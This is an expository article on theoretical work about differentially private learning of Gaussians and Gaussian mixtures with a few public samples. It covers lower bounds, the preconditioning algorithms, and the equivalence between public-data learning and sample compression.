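# Gautam Kamath's theoretical work on private learning with public data

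## Why private estimation needs prior bounds, and what public data means

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for algorithms that analyse records about people. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any output, so someone who sees the output learns very little about that person. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Collecting more data can often make up for the loss, but for some problems no amount of data is enough. For example, under the strictest form of differential privacy, an analyst cannot estimate the centre of a bell curve without knowing in advance roughly where it lies.

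Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist who works on privacy and statistics, asked with several co-authors whether a few public records could remove the need for prior bounds. Bie, Kamath and Singhal (2022), in *Private Estimation with Public Data*, began the study of private estimation that also uses a small public dataset. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2023), in *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data*, then asked more generally whether small quantities of public data can help an analyst learn from sensitive data "even when private learning is impossible". For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions they can, and the number of public samples needed is either d or d + 1.

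Kamath, Alex Bie, Vikrant Singhal and Shai Ben-David were all at the University of Waterloo when they wrote these papers. Clément Canonne, the other author of the 2023 paper, was at the University of Sydney. Bie presented a master's thesis on the subject in June 2023, supervised by Kamath and Ben-David (University of Waterloo, *Master's Thesis Presentation*, 2023). Kamath has since moved to New York University (NYU Courant, *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members*, 2026).

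### Gaussians, distance and sample size

The mean μ and variance σ² determine a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. In d dimensions, each sample is a list of d numbers, such as a patient's height, weight and blood pressure when d = 3. The mean is a vector of d numbers, and a d × d covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance. Σ describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A cloud of samples looks like an ellipsoid centred at μ, and Σ determines its length in each direction.

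To measure the quality of an estimate, the papers use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions p and q give to the same event:

TV(p, q) = sup over events B of |p(B) − q(B)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that can be told apart with certainty from a single sample. The distance between two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 is 0.04 when their means are 0.1 apart and 0.9999994 when their means are 10 apart.

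The sample complexity of a problem is the number of samples n that an algorithm needs to get within a target distance α of the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Without privacy, learning a d-dimensional Gaussian takes on the order of d²/α² samples, which fits the fact that the covariance matrix Σ has about d²/2 free entries. This number does not depend on the Gaussian's mean. The sample average is as accurate when the true mean is a million as when it is zero.

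### Three versions of the guarantee

Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let X and X′ be two datasets of n records that differ in exactly one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every such pair and every set Y of possible outputs

P(M(X) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ Y) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72.

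Pure DP, written ε-DP, is the case δ = 0. It allows no exceptions, so an output that is impossible on X′ must also be impossible on X.

Approximate DP allows a positive δ, which permits rare but complete failures of privacy. For example, an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ and otherwise prints nothing satisfies the inequality with ε = 0. Analysts therefore set δ far below 1/n.

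Concentrated DP lies between these two. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every order a > 1, the Rényi divergence of order a between M(X) and M(X′) is at most ρa. For discrete distributions P and Q this divergence is

D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · log Σ P(x)^a Q(x)^(1−a),

a measure of how far the ratio P/Q strays from 1, with higher orders giving more weight to extreme ratios. The definition suits Gaussian noise, which fails pure DP because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Any ε-DP algorithm is also (ε²/2)-zCDP, and any such algorithm satisfies approximate DP for every δ > 0, with ε larger by a factor of roughly √log(1/δ).

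### Clip and noise

The simplest private estimate of a mean μ requires the analyst to supply a number R and assume that μ lies within distance R of the origin. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, so that only μ is unknown. A typical sample lies about √d from μ, so a ball around the origin with radius λ, a little more than R + √d, will almost certainly contain all n samples. The algorithm clips any point outside this ball by moving it to the ball's surface, then averages the results. Replacing one record can now shift the average by at most 2λ/n. To hide this shift, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2λ/(n√(2ρ)) to each coordinate, and the result satisfies ρ-zCDP.

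The noise is proportional to λ, so a larger R requires more records. Bie and colleagues give the private part of the sample complexity as roughly √d(R + √d)/(α√ρ), in addition to the d/α² needed even without privacy. Pure DP at ε = 1 implies ρ = 1/2. At that level, with d = 1 and R = 10, the clipping radius is about 15, and about 300 records reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. With R = 1,000,000, the same accuracy requires 20 million records, compared with about 100 without privacy.

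Setting R too low is worse. If the analyst sets R = 10 and the true mean is 500, the algorithm clips nearly every record to about 15 and reports a mean of about 15, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

When the covariance is unknown, the analyst must also supply a bound K and assume that the variance in every direction lies between 1 and K. If K is large, the data may be much more spread out in some directions than in others, and noise wide enough to hide a record along the widest direction would swamp the data along the narrowest. R and K are the range parameters of the problem.

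Cleverer algorithms pay much less for them. Mark Bun, Kamath, Thomas Steinke and Zhiwei Steven Wu published a pure-DP method in 2019 that draws up a finite list of candidate distributions covering everything the bounds allow, then privately selects one that fits the data. The number of records it needs grows with the logarithm of the length of the list. For Gaussians the privacy cost comes to about

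(d log(dR/α) + d² log(dK/α))/(αε).

With this method, increasing R a thousandfold adds a fixed amount to n, whereas clipping and adding noise would multiply n by up to a thousand. The method is computationally inefficient, and it still requires R and K, because without them no finite list covers all the possibilities.

### The packing lower bound

Under pure DP, no algorithm can do without the bounds. The short proof starts with a packing, which is a collection of N distributions, every two of them more than α apart in total variation distance. An estimate can be within α/2 of at most one member. Suppose an ε-DP algorithm succeeds on all of them, so that when the n samples come from a member p, its output is within α/2 of p with probability at least 9/10.

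Now fix any one dataset x. Starting from a dataset drawn from p, we can reach x by changing at most n records one at a time, and each change lowers the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε at most. So even on x, the algorithm must output something close to p with probability at least (9/10)e^(−εn). The same goes for each of the N members. The regions around them do not overlap, so these N probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and rearranging gives

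n ≥ (log N − log(10/9))/ε,

with natural logarithms. This is the packing lower bound, which Ben-David and colleagues take from the 2019 paper by Bun, Kamath, Steinke and Wu.

In one dimension, suppose the variance is 1 and the analyst knows only that the mean lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. Means spaced 10 apart across this range give about 200,000 candidates, and any two of them are almost perfectly distinguishable. The logarithm of 200,000 is 12.2, so the bound is about 12 samples at ε = 1 and about 120 at ε = 0.1. Because the candidates are so far apart, the bound applies even if the analyst only needs an estimate within distance 0.49. This many samples are needed just to locate the mean roughly, and a more precise estimate requires more.

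Twelve samples is not many, and widening the range to a trillion in each direction raises the figure only to 26. A cautious analyst might therefore pick a very large R, which often seems reasonable in one dimension, provided the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with R. Clip and noise does not meet that condition. With no bound at all, there are infinitely many candidates, so the right-hand side exceeds every n and no ε-DP algorithm works with any finite dataset. Unknown spread causes the same problem, because there are infinitely many Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, that are also easy to tell apart.

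Estimation under concentrated DP also requires prior bounds. Changing all n records can move the output distribution by only a finite amount, so an infinite packing makes estimation without such bounds impossible.

Approximate DP avoids the need for prior bounds, at least for Gaussians. In 2018 Vishesh Karwa and Salil Vadhan showed that in one dimension a logarithmic dependence on the range parameters is both necessary and sufficient under pure DP, and that approximate DP removes it. Their algorithm uses a stability-based histogram, which divides the whole line into infinitely many intervals, counts the records in each, adds noise to the non-empty counts only, and releases those that exceed a threshold. The crowded intervals show where the mean is. The noise could push an interval with a single person's record past the threshold and expose that person, but the threshold is high enough to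 keep the probability of this below δ. Pure DP doesn't allow even this small probability, because without that record the interval would be empty and its release would have probability zero. Pure DP requires the probabilities with and without the record to be within a factor of e^ε of each other, which is impossible when one is zero and the other is positive.

Several groups extended the result to d dimensions in 2021 and 2022. Their algorithms need no R or K, but their sample complexity grows with log(1/δ). The more serious drawback is that everyone in the dataset gets a weaker privacy guarantee. Bie and colleagues instead keep pure or concentrated DP for nearly everyone and give no protection to a handful of records.

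### What counts as public data

A public-private algorithm A takes a public dataset x̃ of m samples and a private dataset x of n samples. It is ε-DP in the public-private sense if, for every fixed x̃, A(x̃, ·) is ε-DP as a function of the private data. The definitions for concentrated and approximate DP are analogous. Ben-David and colleagues credit the definition to Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer, who used it for classification in *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014). Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019) studied classification in the same setting in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, using the original name, semi-private learning.

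Because the privacy condition applies for every public dataset, it must hold even if the public samples are unrepresentative, come from the wrong population, or were planted by an attacker. In the basic setting, accuracy is required only when both datasets consist of independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The output must then be within α of that distribution with probability at least 1 − β over those draws and the algorithm's own randomness. Bad public data can therefore make the estimate inaccurate without weakening the protection of the private records.

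The public records get no privacy protection. The algorithm's output can depend on them to any degree and can even reproduce them. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026), which covers settings where people choose different levels of privacy, treats public points as the extreme case ε = ∞.

"Public" is a technical label, and the records need not be available to anyone but the analyst. Bie and colleagues imagine a small fraction of users who opt out of privacy, which would yield a few samples from the same population as the private data. Alon and colleagues describe "opt-in" users who offer or sell their data to companies. The other familiar source is text and images from the web, which are available in vast quantities but are often quite unlike the private data. The definition assumes that the people behind the public records need no privacy protection, and whoever assembles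 the dataset has to judge whether that is true.

With no public samples (m = 0), the definition reduces to ordinary differential privacy and the packing bound applies in full. Once m reaches the order of d²/α², the analyst can learn the Gaussian from the public samples alone. For d = 10 and α = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 public samples, so public data is only of interest here if far fewer are enough.

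The packing argument relies on a limit on how much the output can change when the private records change, and no such limit applies to the public records. In the example with 200,000 candidate means, a single public sample lies within 5 of the true mean with probability 0.9999994. The candidate nearest to that sample is therefore almost certainly the right one, and the private data is no longer needed to find it.

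## Learning Gaussians and separated mixtures with a few public samples

When the public and private data come from the same Gaussian, the public samples can provide the bounds that the analyst would otherwise have to guess. Bie and colleagues use these samples to shift and rescale the private data so that it fits inside a region of known size, then run an existing private estimator on the result.

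### One sample when the covariance is known

Suppose the covariance is the identity matrix and only the mean μ is unknown. The algorithm subtracts a single public sample x̃ from every private record. The shifted records come from a Gaussian with mean μ − x̃, and because x̃ is itself a draw from the distribution, this new mean is only about √d from the origin. With probability at least 1 − β/2, the distance is no more than

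R = √(d + 2√(d log(2/β)) + 2 log(2/β)).

For d = 50 and β = 0.01, the three terms under the root are 50, 32.6 and 10.6, so R is about 9.7. The algorithm runs a private mean estimator with this R on the shifted records, then adds x̃ back to the result. R depends only on d and β, both of which the analyst knows.

With clip and noise at ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 private records, the clipping radius is about 21 and the added noise has length about 0.3. The sampling error, which would remain even without privacy, is about 0.22. Without public data, an analyst who knew only that the mean was within 7,071 of the origin would have to add noise of length about 100.

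More public samples would improve this very little. Even an analyst who knew μ exactly would need a clipping radius of about 11, because the private records scatter around their mean.

Up to logarithmic factors, clip and noise with one public sample needs d/α² + d/(α√ρ) private samples. The same shift works with pure-DP estimators. With it, the computationally inefficient candidate-list method of Bun and his co-authors needs about d/α² + d/(αε) private samples. A computationally efficient estimator that Samuel Hopkins, Kamath and Mahbod Majid published in 2022 needs about d/α² + d/(α²ε), so at α = 0.1 its privacy term is ten times larger than the candidate-list method's. If the covariance is known but is not the identity, the analyst first rescales the data to make it the identity.

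The private records stay protected because, for a fixed public sample, each shifted record depends on exactly one private record. Replacing one person's data therefore changes one input to the private estimator, and its privacy guarantee already covers such a change. Adding x̃ back uses no private information.

### A simulation with CoinPress

Bie and colleagues tested the one-sample method by combining it with an estimator that Sourav Biswas, Yihe Dong, Kamath and Jonathan Ullman introduced in *CoinPress* (2020). CoinPress clips the data and adds noise in rounds, using each noisy mean to choose a smaller ball for the next round. It is a strong baseline because it handles a large R much better than a single round of clipping and adding noise does.

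The private data came from a 50-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance, whose mean had the same value in every coordinate, either 10, 100 or 1,000. These means are about 71, 707 and 7,071 from the origin, and the researchers gave CoinPress the exact distance in each case as its bound R. The public-private version instead set R from one public sample. Both ran at ρ = 0.5. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times and averaged the errors after discarding the most extreme ones.

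One public sample reduced the error significantly when the prior bound was weak. The benefit was clearest with coordinates of 1,000, where the public-private version's error stayed much closer to that of a non-private estimate. The set-up favored CoinPress in one way, since an analyst who did not know the mean would have to choose an R larger than the true distance. But the simulation covers only synthetic data with a known covariance, and Bie and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave thorough tuning and evaluation to future work.

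### d + 1 samples when the covariance is unknown

One point reveals nothing about how widely the data spreads. When both μ and Σ are unknown, the algorithm uses d + 1 public samples x̃₁, …, x̃_(d+1) and proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute the public mean μ̂ and the public covariance Σ̂ = (1/d) Σᵢ (x̃ᵢ − μ̂)(x̃ᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ.
2. Replace each private record x with y = Σ̂^(−1/2)(x − μ̂)/√L, where L is a number computed from d and β.
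3. Run a private Gaussian estimator on the transformed records, with range parameters R and K also computed from d and β. Call its output m and S.
4. Undo the transformation, which gives √L · Σ̂^(1/2)m + μ̂ as the estimate of the mean and L · Σ̂^(1/2)SΣ̂^(1/2) as the estimate of the covariance.

The first two steps are the preconditioning. Multiplying by Σ̂^(−1/2) shrinks the data in directions where the public samples are spread out and stretches it in directions where they are bunched together. If Σ̂ equaled the true covariance, the transformed data would have the same variance in every direction. An invertible shift and rescaling leaves total variation distance unchanged, so an estimate within α of the transformed distribution is still within α after step 4.

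The method needs d + 1 points because its second step requires Σ̂ to be invertible. In the plane, two points lie on a line, so the estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero. Three points that are not on a line show some spread in every direction. In general, the deviations of d points from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most d − 1 dimensions. With d + 1 points from a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix, the deviations span all d dimensions with probability 1.

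An estimate from so few points is crude, but the distribution of its relative error is the same for every Gaussian. Measured in units of the true spread, Σ̂ has the same distribution as the average of WWᵀ over d independent standard Gaussian vectors W. Standard results on random matrices then bound the error. When d is large, Σ̂ rarely overstates the variance in any direction by much more than a factor of four. It can understate the variance by far more, but with high probability by no more than a factor of 9d²/β².

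After preconditioning, the variance in every direction therefore lies between 1 and some K of order d² log(1/β)/β². For d = 50 and a failure probability of 0.01 in the public step, K is about 1.4 billion and the bound R on the mean is about 200,000. These bounds are far too loose for clipping and adding noise, but the number of samples needed by the estimators that Bie and colleagues use in step 3 grows at most logarithmically with R and K, and the natural logarithm of 1.4 billion is only 21. K is the same whether the original data was a thousand or a trillion times wider in one direction than in another.

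The resulting private sample complexity, again up to logarithmic factors, is

n ≈ d²/α² + d²/(αε).

This holds for (ε²/2)-zCDP with an efficient algorithm and for ε-DP with an inefficient one. The first term is the number of samples needed to learn a Gaussian without privacy. For d = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives on the order of 10,000 private samples, with 11 public ones. The privacy argument is the same as with one public sample.

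The gap in efficiency has since narrowed. *Privately Estimating a Gaussian* (2022) gives the first efficient pure-DP algorithm for estimating a covariance matrix in high dimensions, with a nearly optimal number of samples. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) builds polynomial-time private estimators for the mean and covariance from algorithms that tolerate corrupted data. Preconditioning only has to supply the bounds, so an analyst can use a newer estimator in step 3 without changing the other steps.

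An unknown covariance makes private mean estimation harder for other algorithms too. In *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) measured the error of a private mean estimate relative to the data's spread in each direction. They constructed cases in which no (ε, δ)-DP algorithm with n ≤ d − 2 private samples achieves a finite error with probability above nδ. An algorithm given the covariance can achieve a finite error with essentially any number of samples.

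### Truncating data with a public second-moment matrix

A later method applies the same rescaling to regression. Cao, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments*, multiply each private record by Σ̂^(−1/2), where Σ̂ is now the average of vvᵀ over the public samples v. They then clip the result at radius √(d(1 + log(2n/η))), where η is a small failure probability. As with preconditioning, the radius does not depend on the private data. It is about 11.8 when d = 10, n = 10,000 and η = 0.05.

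Cao and colleagues' method covers sub-Gaussian data, meaning data whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It does not subtract the public mean. It requires a better public estimate because the algorithm adds noise to a matrix and inverts it, which is unstable if the data is much narrower in some directions than in others. Bie and colleagues can accept a K in the billions because a private estimator refines the result, but Cao and colleagues need the transformed data to be nearly round from the start, which takes a constant multiple of d public samples.

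The algorithm needs only the matrix Σ̂, not the public records behind it. Cao and colleagues argue that such a summary is easier to obtain and safer for privacy. It may well be easier to obtain, but an exact summary is not automatically safe. *CoinPress* points out that releasing even a dataset's exact average can reveal sensitive information about the people in it.

In the experiments, the public matrix made private regression more accurate and more stable. On a dataset of 4,898 white wines, 245 of which were treated as public, private ridge regression came closer to the non-private coefficients with the public matrix than without it. On 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, private logistic regression without regularisation failed to converge on private data alone but converged with the public matrix.

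Some of these tests offered very little privacy. Under the guarantee, telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of variance 1 whose means differ by a chosen amount. In a wine experiment on regularisation, that amount was 20, so the curves barely overlap and the guarantee provides almost no protection.

### Mixtures of well-separated Gaussians

Many populations consist of several groups, so a single Gaussian describes them badly. In a mixture of k Gaussians, each sample comes from group i with probability wᵢ and is drawn from that group's Gaussian, with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. The samples are unlabeled, and the learner must recover every weight, mean and covariance. Bie and colleagues' algorithms first sort the private records into groups, then estimate each group's Gaussian separately.

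Sorting is only feasible if the groups are far enough apart. The condition is that for every pair of groups

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ ≥ C · (√k + 1/√wᵢ + 1/√wⱼ) · max(σᵢ, σⱼ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of group i in its widest direction and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The required distance grows with the number of groups and with the rarity of the smallest ones, but apart from logarithmic factors it does not grow with d.

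The constants are large. The formal definition multiplies the two weight terms by 10, so with ten equally common groups these terms alone require the means to be 63 standard deviations apart. Another assumption rules out groups that are too flat, which implies that d is at least 8 log²(Nk/β), where N is the total number of samples. With a million samples, ten groups and β = 0.01, that is about 3,400 dimensions. A dataset with thirty measurements per patient has far too few dimensions for the theorems to apply.

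When the dimension d is large, a round group's samples lie about √d standard deviations from its mean, or about 58 when d = 3,400. The groups can therefore be as wide as the gaps between them. Principal component analysis (PCA) addresses this by projecting the data onto the k directions in which it varies most. This roughly preserves the distances between the means but shrinks each group's radius from about √d to about √k standard deviations.

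A private version of PCA adds noise to the matrix from which it computes these directions. The noise is proportional to the square of the radius of a ball containing the data, so a loose ball adds much more noise. In *Differentially Private Algorithms for Learning Mixtures of Separated Gaussians* (2019), Kamath, Sheffet and colleagues had to find tight balls using only private data. Bie and colleagues report that the clustering step in that paper needs about d^1.5 · k^9.06 private samples.

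With public data, the number of private samples needed falls to about d^1.5 · k^2.5, where d is the dimension and k is the number of groups. For ten groups, the factor that depends on k falls from k^9.06, about 1.1 billion, to k^2.5, about 316. The method needs on the order of log(k/β)/w_min public samples to ensure that every group appears in the public data, where w_min is the smallest mixture weight and β is the allowed probability of failure. For ten equally common groups and β = 0.01, that is roughly 70 times a constant, whatever the dimension.

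The algorithm finds the public point whose nearest neighbour is farthest away. That distance gives the approximate width of the widest group. The algorithm then grows a ball from this point until no public samples lie just outside it. The final radius is at most about k times the width of the largest group inside. Finally, the algorithm runs private PCA on the private records within the ball.

The algorithm searches the projected data for a smaller ball with many points inside, many points far away and almost none in between. It uses public samples to propose a ball and noisy counts of private records to confirm it. If it finds such a ball, it splits the data and repeats the process on each part. Otherwise it treats the records as a single group.

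The exponent 2.5 also comes from this procedure. Squaring a radius that is k times too large contributes a factor of k², and dividing the privacy budget among up to 2k rounds contributes a factor of √k. Estimating the k groups afterwards does not divide the budget further, because each person's record belongs to only one group.

With about d times as many public samples, ordinary PCA on the public data is accurate enough for the algorithm to do all the sorting with it. The algorithm then uses the private records only to estimate the groups. Each group has more than d + 1 public samples, so preconditioning can remove the range parameters under concentrated DP as well.

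| Public samples, up to constants | Private samples for clustering, approximate DP | Range bounds, approximate DP | Range bounds, concentrated DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | d^1.5 · k^9.06/ε | Needed | No algorithm given |
| log(k/β)/w_min | d^1.5 · k^2.5/ε | Not needed | Needed to estimate the groups |
| d · log(k/β)/w_min | 0 | Not needed | Not needed |

How many private samples the larger public dataset saves depends on k. With equally common groups, privacy adds about d²k/(αε) private samples to the number needed to estimate them. For d = 5,000 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the old sample requirement for clustering exceeded this with three or more groups, while the new one exceeds it only above about 80. Under approximate DP, the first small batch of public samples therefore brings most of the benefit unless there are very many groups. The larger batch is more useful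 under concentrated DP, because without it the analyst must still supply R and K.

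## How many public samples are necessary

For Gaussians in d dimensions with unknown mean and covariance, d + 1 public samples are enough. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether fewer would do, and how many public samples are required for other classes of distributions, where a class is the set of distributions the analyst considers possible. They proved that under pure DP, the number of public samples required matches, up to constant factors, the number of samples required for two tasks unrelated to privacy: compressing a distribution into a few of its own samples, and narrowing the class down to a finite list.

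### Compression, lists and public data

In a sample compression scheme, a sender knows the true distribution and has m samples from it. The sender passes τ of the samples and t additional bits to a receiver, who knows the class of distributions it belongs to but not the distribution itself. The receiver must reconstruct the distribution to within a chosen distance, with high probability over the samples. Hassan Ashtiani, Ben-David and four co-authors developed these schemes to study learning without privacy.

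One sample and six bits are enough, about 99% of the time, to reconstruct a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 to within 1/60 in total variation distance. The sample lies within 2.65 of the true mean with that probability. A grid of 64 candidate means, spaced 0.083 apart and centred on the sample, covers that range, and six bits identify the grid point nearest to the true mean.

A compression scheme yields a public-private learner. Because the true distribution is unknown, the learner tries every message the sender might have sent. It decodes every combination of τ public samples and a t-bit string, which produces a finite set of candidates, one of which is probably close to the true distribution. The learner then uses the private records to choose among the candidates with the pure-DP selection method of Bun and his co-authors. The chosen candidate's error is at most three times that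 of the best candidate, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With enough data to reduce that term to α/2, a scheme accurate to α/6 gives a total error of at most 3 · α/6 + α/2 = α.

The private cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the learner needs about

n ≈ (1/α² + 1/(αε)) · (t + τ log m + log(1/β))

private samples. For d-dimensional Gaussians, the known scheme uses on the order of d samples and d² log(d/α) bits. This roughly recovers the earlier private sample complexity, with on the order of d log(1/β) public samples.

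Conversely, a public-private learner yields a list learner, which is an algorithm that turns m samples into a finite list of distributions, at least one of them probably within α of the truth. The proof fixes a public dataset and considers only the distributions on which the learner would succeed with that dataset, meaning that it gets within α/2 at least nine times in ten. With the public data fixed, the learner is an ordinary ε-DP algorithm, so the packing bound applies to this smaller set. The set can contain at most

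(10/9) · exp(εn)

distributions that are all more than α apart. Take as many such distributions as possible. Every other member of the set lies within α of one of them, since otherwise it could join them, so they can serve as the list.

The true distribution must also belong to the set for most public datasets. If it were missing with probability above β, the learner would fail with probability above β/10. This is impossible because the learner is chosen to fail with probability at most β/10.

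With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, the list could have more than 10^434 entries. Its size doesn't matter as long as it is finite, which it is for any finite n. So if no algorithm can produce a finite list from m samples, no number of private records can make up for having only m public ones.

Finally, a list learner yields a compression scheme. The sender runs the list learner on the samples, finds the entry closest to the true distribution, and sends the samples with that entry's index. The receiver runs the same list learner on those samples and looks up the entry. Even for a list of 10^434 entries, the index takes about 1,440 bits.

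Ben-David and colleagues conclude that "the role of public data is precisely for bounding". Public samples cut the infinite collection of candidates down to a finite one. Apart from constant factors, the number of public samples needed for this does not depend on the privacy parameter ε, although stronger privacy does require more private records.

### Mixtures without separation

The equivalence lets any known compression scheme serve as a public-private learner. For arbitrary mixtures of k Gaussians in d dimensions, it gives, ignoring logarithms,

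m ≈ kd/α public samples and n ≈ kd²/α² + kd²/(αε) private samples.

The groups may overlap completely. The factor k/α comes from the rarer groups. A group with a share well below α/k barely affects the overall distribution, so the scheme can ignore it. A group with a share of α/k supplies about one in every k/α samples, and the scheme needs about d samples from each group it describes. For three groups in ten dimensions with α = 0.1, this is about 300 public samples, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 30,000 to learn the mixture from public data alone.

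Bie and colleagues needed widely separated groups because they estimated the parameters of each one. Ben-David and colleagues estimated only the density (the overall distribution). If two equally common groups have variance 1 and means 0.01 apart, a single Gaussian is an excellent estimate of their combined density, but it doesn't distinguish the two groups. An analyst who wants to describe subpopulations of patients therefore still needs the groups to be separated.

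For density estimation, the newer learner also satisfies pure rather than concentrated DP, and its private sample complexity depends on the number of groups, k, instead of 1/w_min, where w_min is the share of the rarest group. If there are three groups and the rarest makes up 1% of the population, this factor is 3 instead of 100. When the groups are equally common, however, the earlier method uses fewer public samples by a factor of about 1/α, and it runs in polynomial time.

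Arbitrary Gaussian mixtures can be learned under approximate DP without public data. *Sample-Efficient Private Learning of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2024) gives a lower bound of about kd²/α² + kd²/(αε) + k log(1/δ)/(αε) samples for this setting. The first two terms match the private sample complexity of the public-private learner. Public samples therefore allow a stricter guarantee than approximate DP with no more private samples, up to logarithmic factors, than approximate DP already requires.

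Compression schemes for a class can also be combined into schemes for mixtures and products of its members. Mixtures of k members need about (k/α) log(k/β) times as many public samples as the class itself. A product of k members describes k independent measurements, each with its own distribution from the class. Products need only about log(k/β) times as many public samples as a single member, although the learner must estimate each member to within about α/k. A Gaussian with d independent coordinates is a product of d one-dimensional Gaussians, so on the order of log(d/β) public samples are enough. General Gaussians need about d public samples because the learner doesn't know how the coordinates vary together.

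### Why d − 1 samples are too few

Ben-David and colleagues showed that general Gaussians need about d public samples by constructing Gaussians that no finite list can cover after only d − 1 samples. Each is nearly flat, like a pancake in three dimensions, with standard deviation 1/k in one thin direction and 1 in every other. Here k measures flatness, not the number of groups. The mean can lie anywhere in a fixed (d − 1)-dimensional disc, and the thin direction can point almost anywhere.

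In the plane, d − 1 is one sample, and these Gaussians look like narrow bands around a line. For every possible mean in the disc, which is a short segment here, some line passes through both the mean and the sample. In d dimensions, at least one direction is perpendicular to all d − 1 arrows from a possible mean to the samples, so a flat Gaussian centred at that mean and thin in that direction fits the samples well.

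The proof compares two shares of the whole family:

- The Gaussians that fit the samples make up at least about 1/k^(d−1) of the family. Their mean is free, but their thin direction must be correct to within an angle of about 1/k, and that direction has d − 1 degrees of freedom.
- The Gaussians close to any one list entry make up at most about 1/k^d. They must match the entry's thin direction equally well, and their mean must also match to within about 1/k along it.

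Each entry in the list covers only about 1/k of the Gaussians that fit the samples, so the list needs on the order of k entries. Because k has no upper limit, no finite list is long enough, and therefore no number of private records is sufficient.

A significant weakness of the theorem is that it rules out learning from d − 1 public samples only when the target error is below about η/6,400. Here η is a lower bound on the probability that all the samples fall in a particular region, and it shrinks exponentially with d. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning a 50-dimensional Gaussian to within 0.1 from far fewer than 50 public samples.

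### One dimension, and the choice between d and d + 1

Ben-David and colleagues also leave open whether the exact number is d or d + 1. A short argument settles the question in one dimension. It is not in their paper, but it relies only on their reduction to list learning.

Suppose a Gaussian's standard deviation is a power of ten from 1 to 10^N, and its mean may lie anywhere in a range vastly wider than 10^N. A single public sample is then about equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, whatever the standard deviation, so it gives almost no information about the scale. Two Gaussians whose standard deviations differ by a factor of ten or more are at least 0.79 apart in total variation distance, whatever their means. No list entry can be within 0.39 of both, so a list with ℓ entries covers at most ℓ of the N + 1 scales. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no finite list works with one public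 sample, but two samples are enough.

The argument appears to extend to every dimension. If the last coordinate is an unknown linear function of the other d − 1, plus noise of unknown scale, then the function has d coefficients, counting the constant. It can therefore fit d samples exactly, which leaves no residual for estimating the noise scale. If this argument is correct, d + 1 is the exact number of public samples needed for every d. The target error could also stay fixed at just under 0.2 instead of shrinking with the dimension.

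### When accuracy requires more public data

For a single Gaussian, the d + 1 public samples are enough at any target accuracy, but Ben-David and colleagues note that Gaussian mixtures need on the order of 1/α public samples to reach error α. Suppose 2% of a population belongs to a group that could be anywhere, and the target error is 1%. An estimate that misses the group is off by about 2%. With 50 public samples, the chance that none comes from the group is about 36%, and then the public data contains no information about where the group is.

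Classification has a similar threshold. The learner sees labeled examples and must find a rule that predicts the labels, such as "positive if the measurement exceeds c". The VC dimension measures how rich a collection of rules is by the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of this kind. Alon and colleagues showed that about VC/α public examples and VC/α² private ones are enough for any collection of rules, even under pure DP and with unlabeled public examples.

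They also proved that for any collection of rules, either pure DP can learn it with no public data, or every public-private learner needs on the order of 1/α public examples. At an error of 1%, for example, ten public examples cannot make an otherwise impossible problem learnable. For many collections, including the rules with an unknown cut-off c, this requirement still applies under approximate DP. The examples in classification can follow any distribution, so they may rarely fall in the region where two rules disagree, just as samples from a mixture may rarely come from a small group.

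Ben-David and colleagues adapted the VC approach to distributions. The total variation distance between two densities f and g equals the difference in the probability they assign to the set where f exceeds g. The true probabilities of all such sets are therefore enough to identify the right distribution. Their algorithm uses public samples to choose a finite number of sets that approximate all the others. It then privately estimates the probabilities of those sets and outputs the distribution that best fits the estimates.

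If v is the VC dimension of the collection of sets, this takes about v/α public samples, compared with v/α² for learning from public data alone. For Gaussians, v is on the order of d², so the method requires about d²/α public samples. With d = 10 and α = 0.1, that is on the order of 1,000, although 11 are enough. The VC dimension is thus a poor guide to how much public data a class needs, and Ben-David and colleagues leave open which property of a class makes the number of public samples needed independent of α.

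### Learners without practical algorithms

These results cover how many samples a learner needs, but mostly not how long it takes to run. A learner that tries every possible message takes time exponential in the number of samples. The general results on mixtures and products are even less practical because they rely on the step from public-private learning to list learning, which proves that a list exists without giving a way to compute it.

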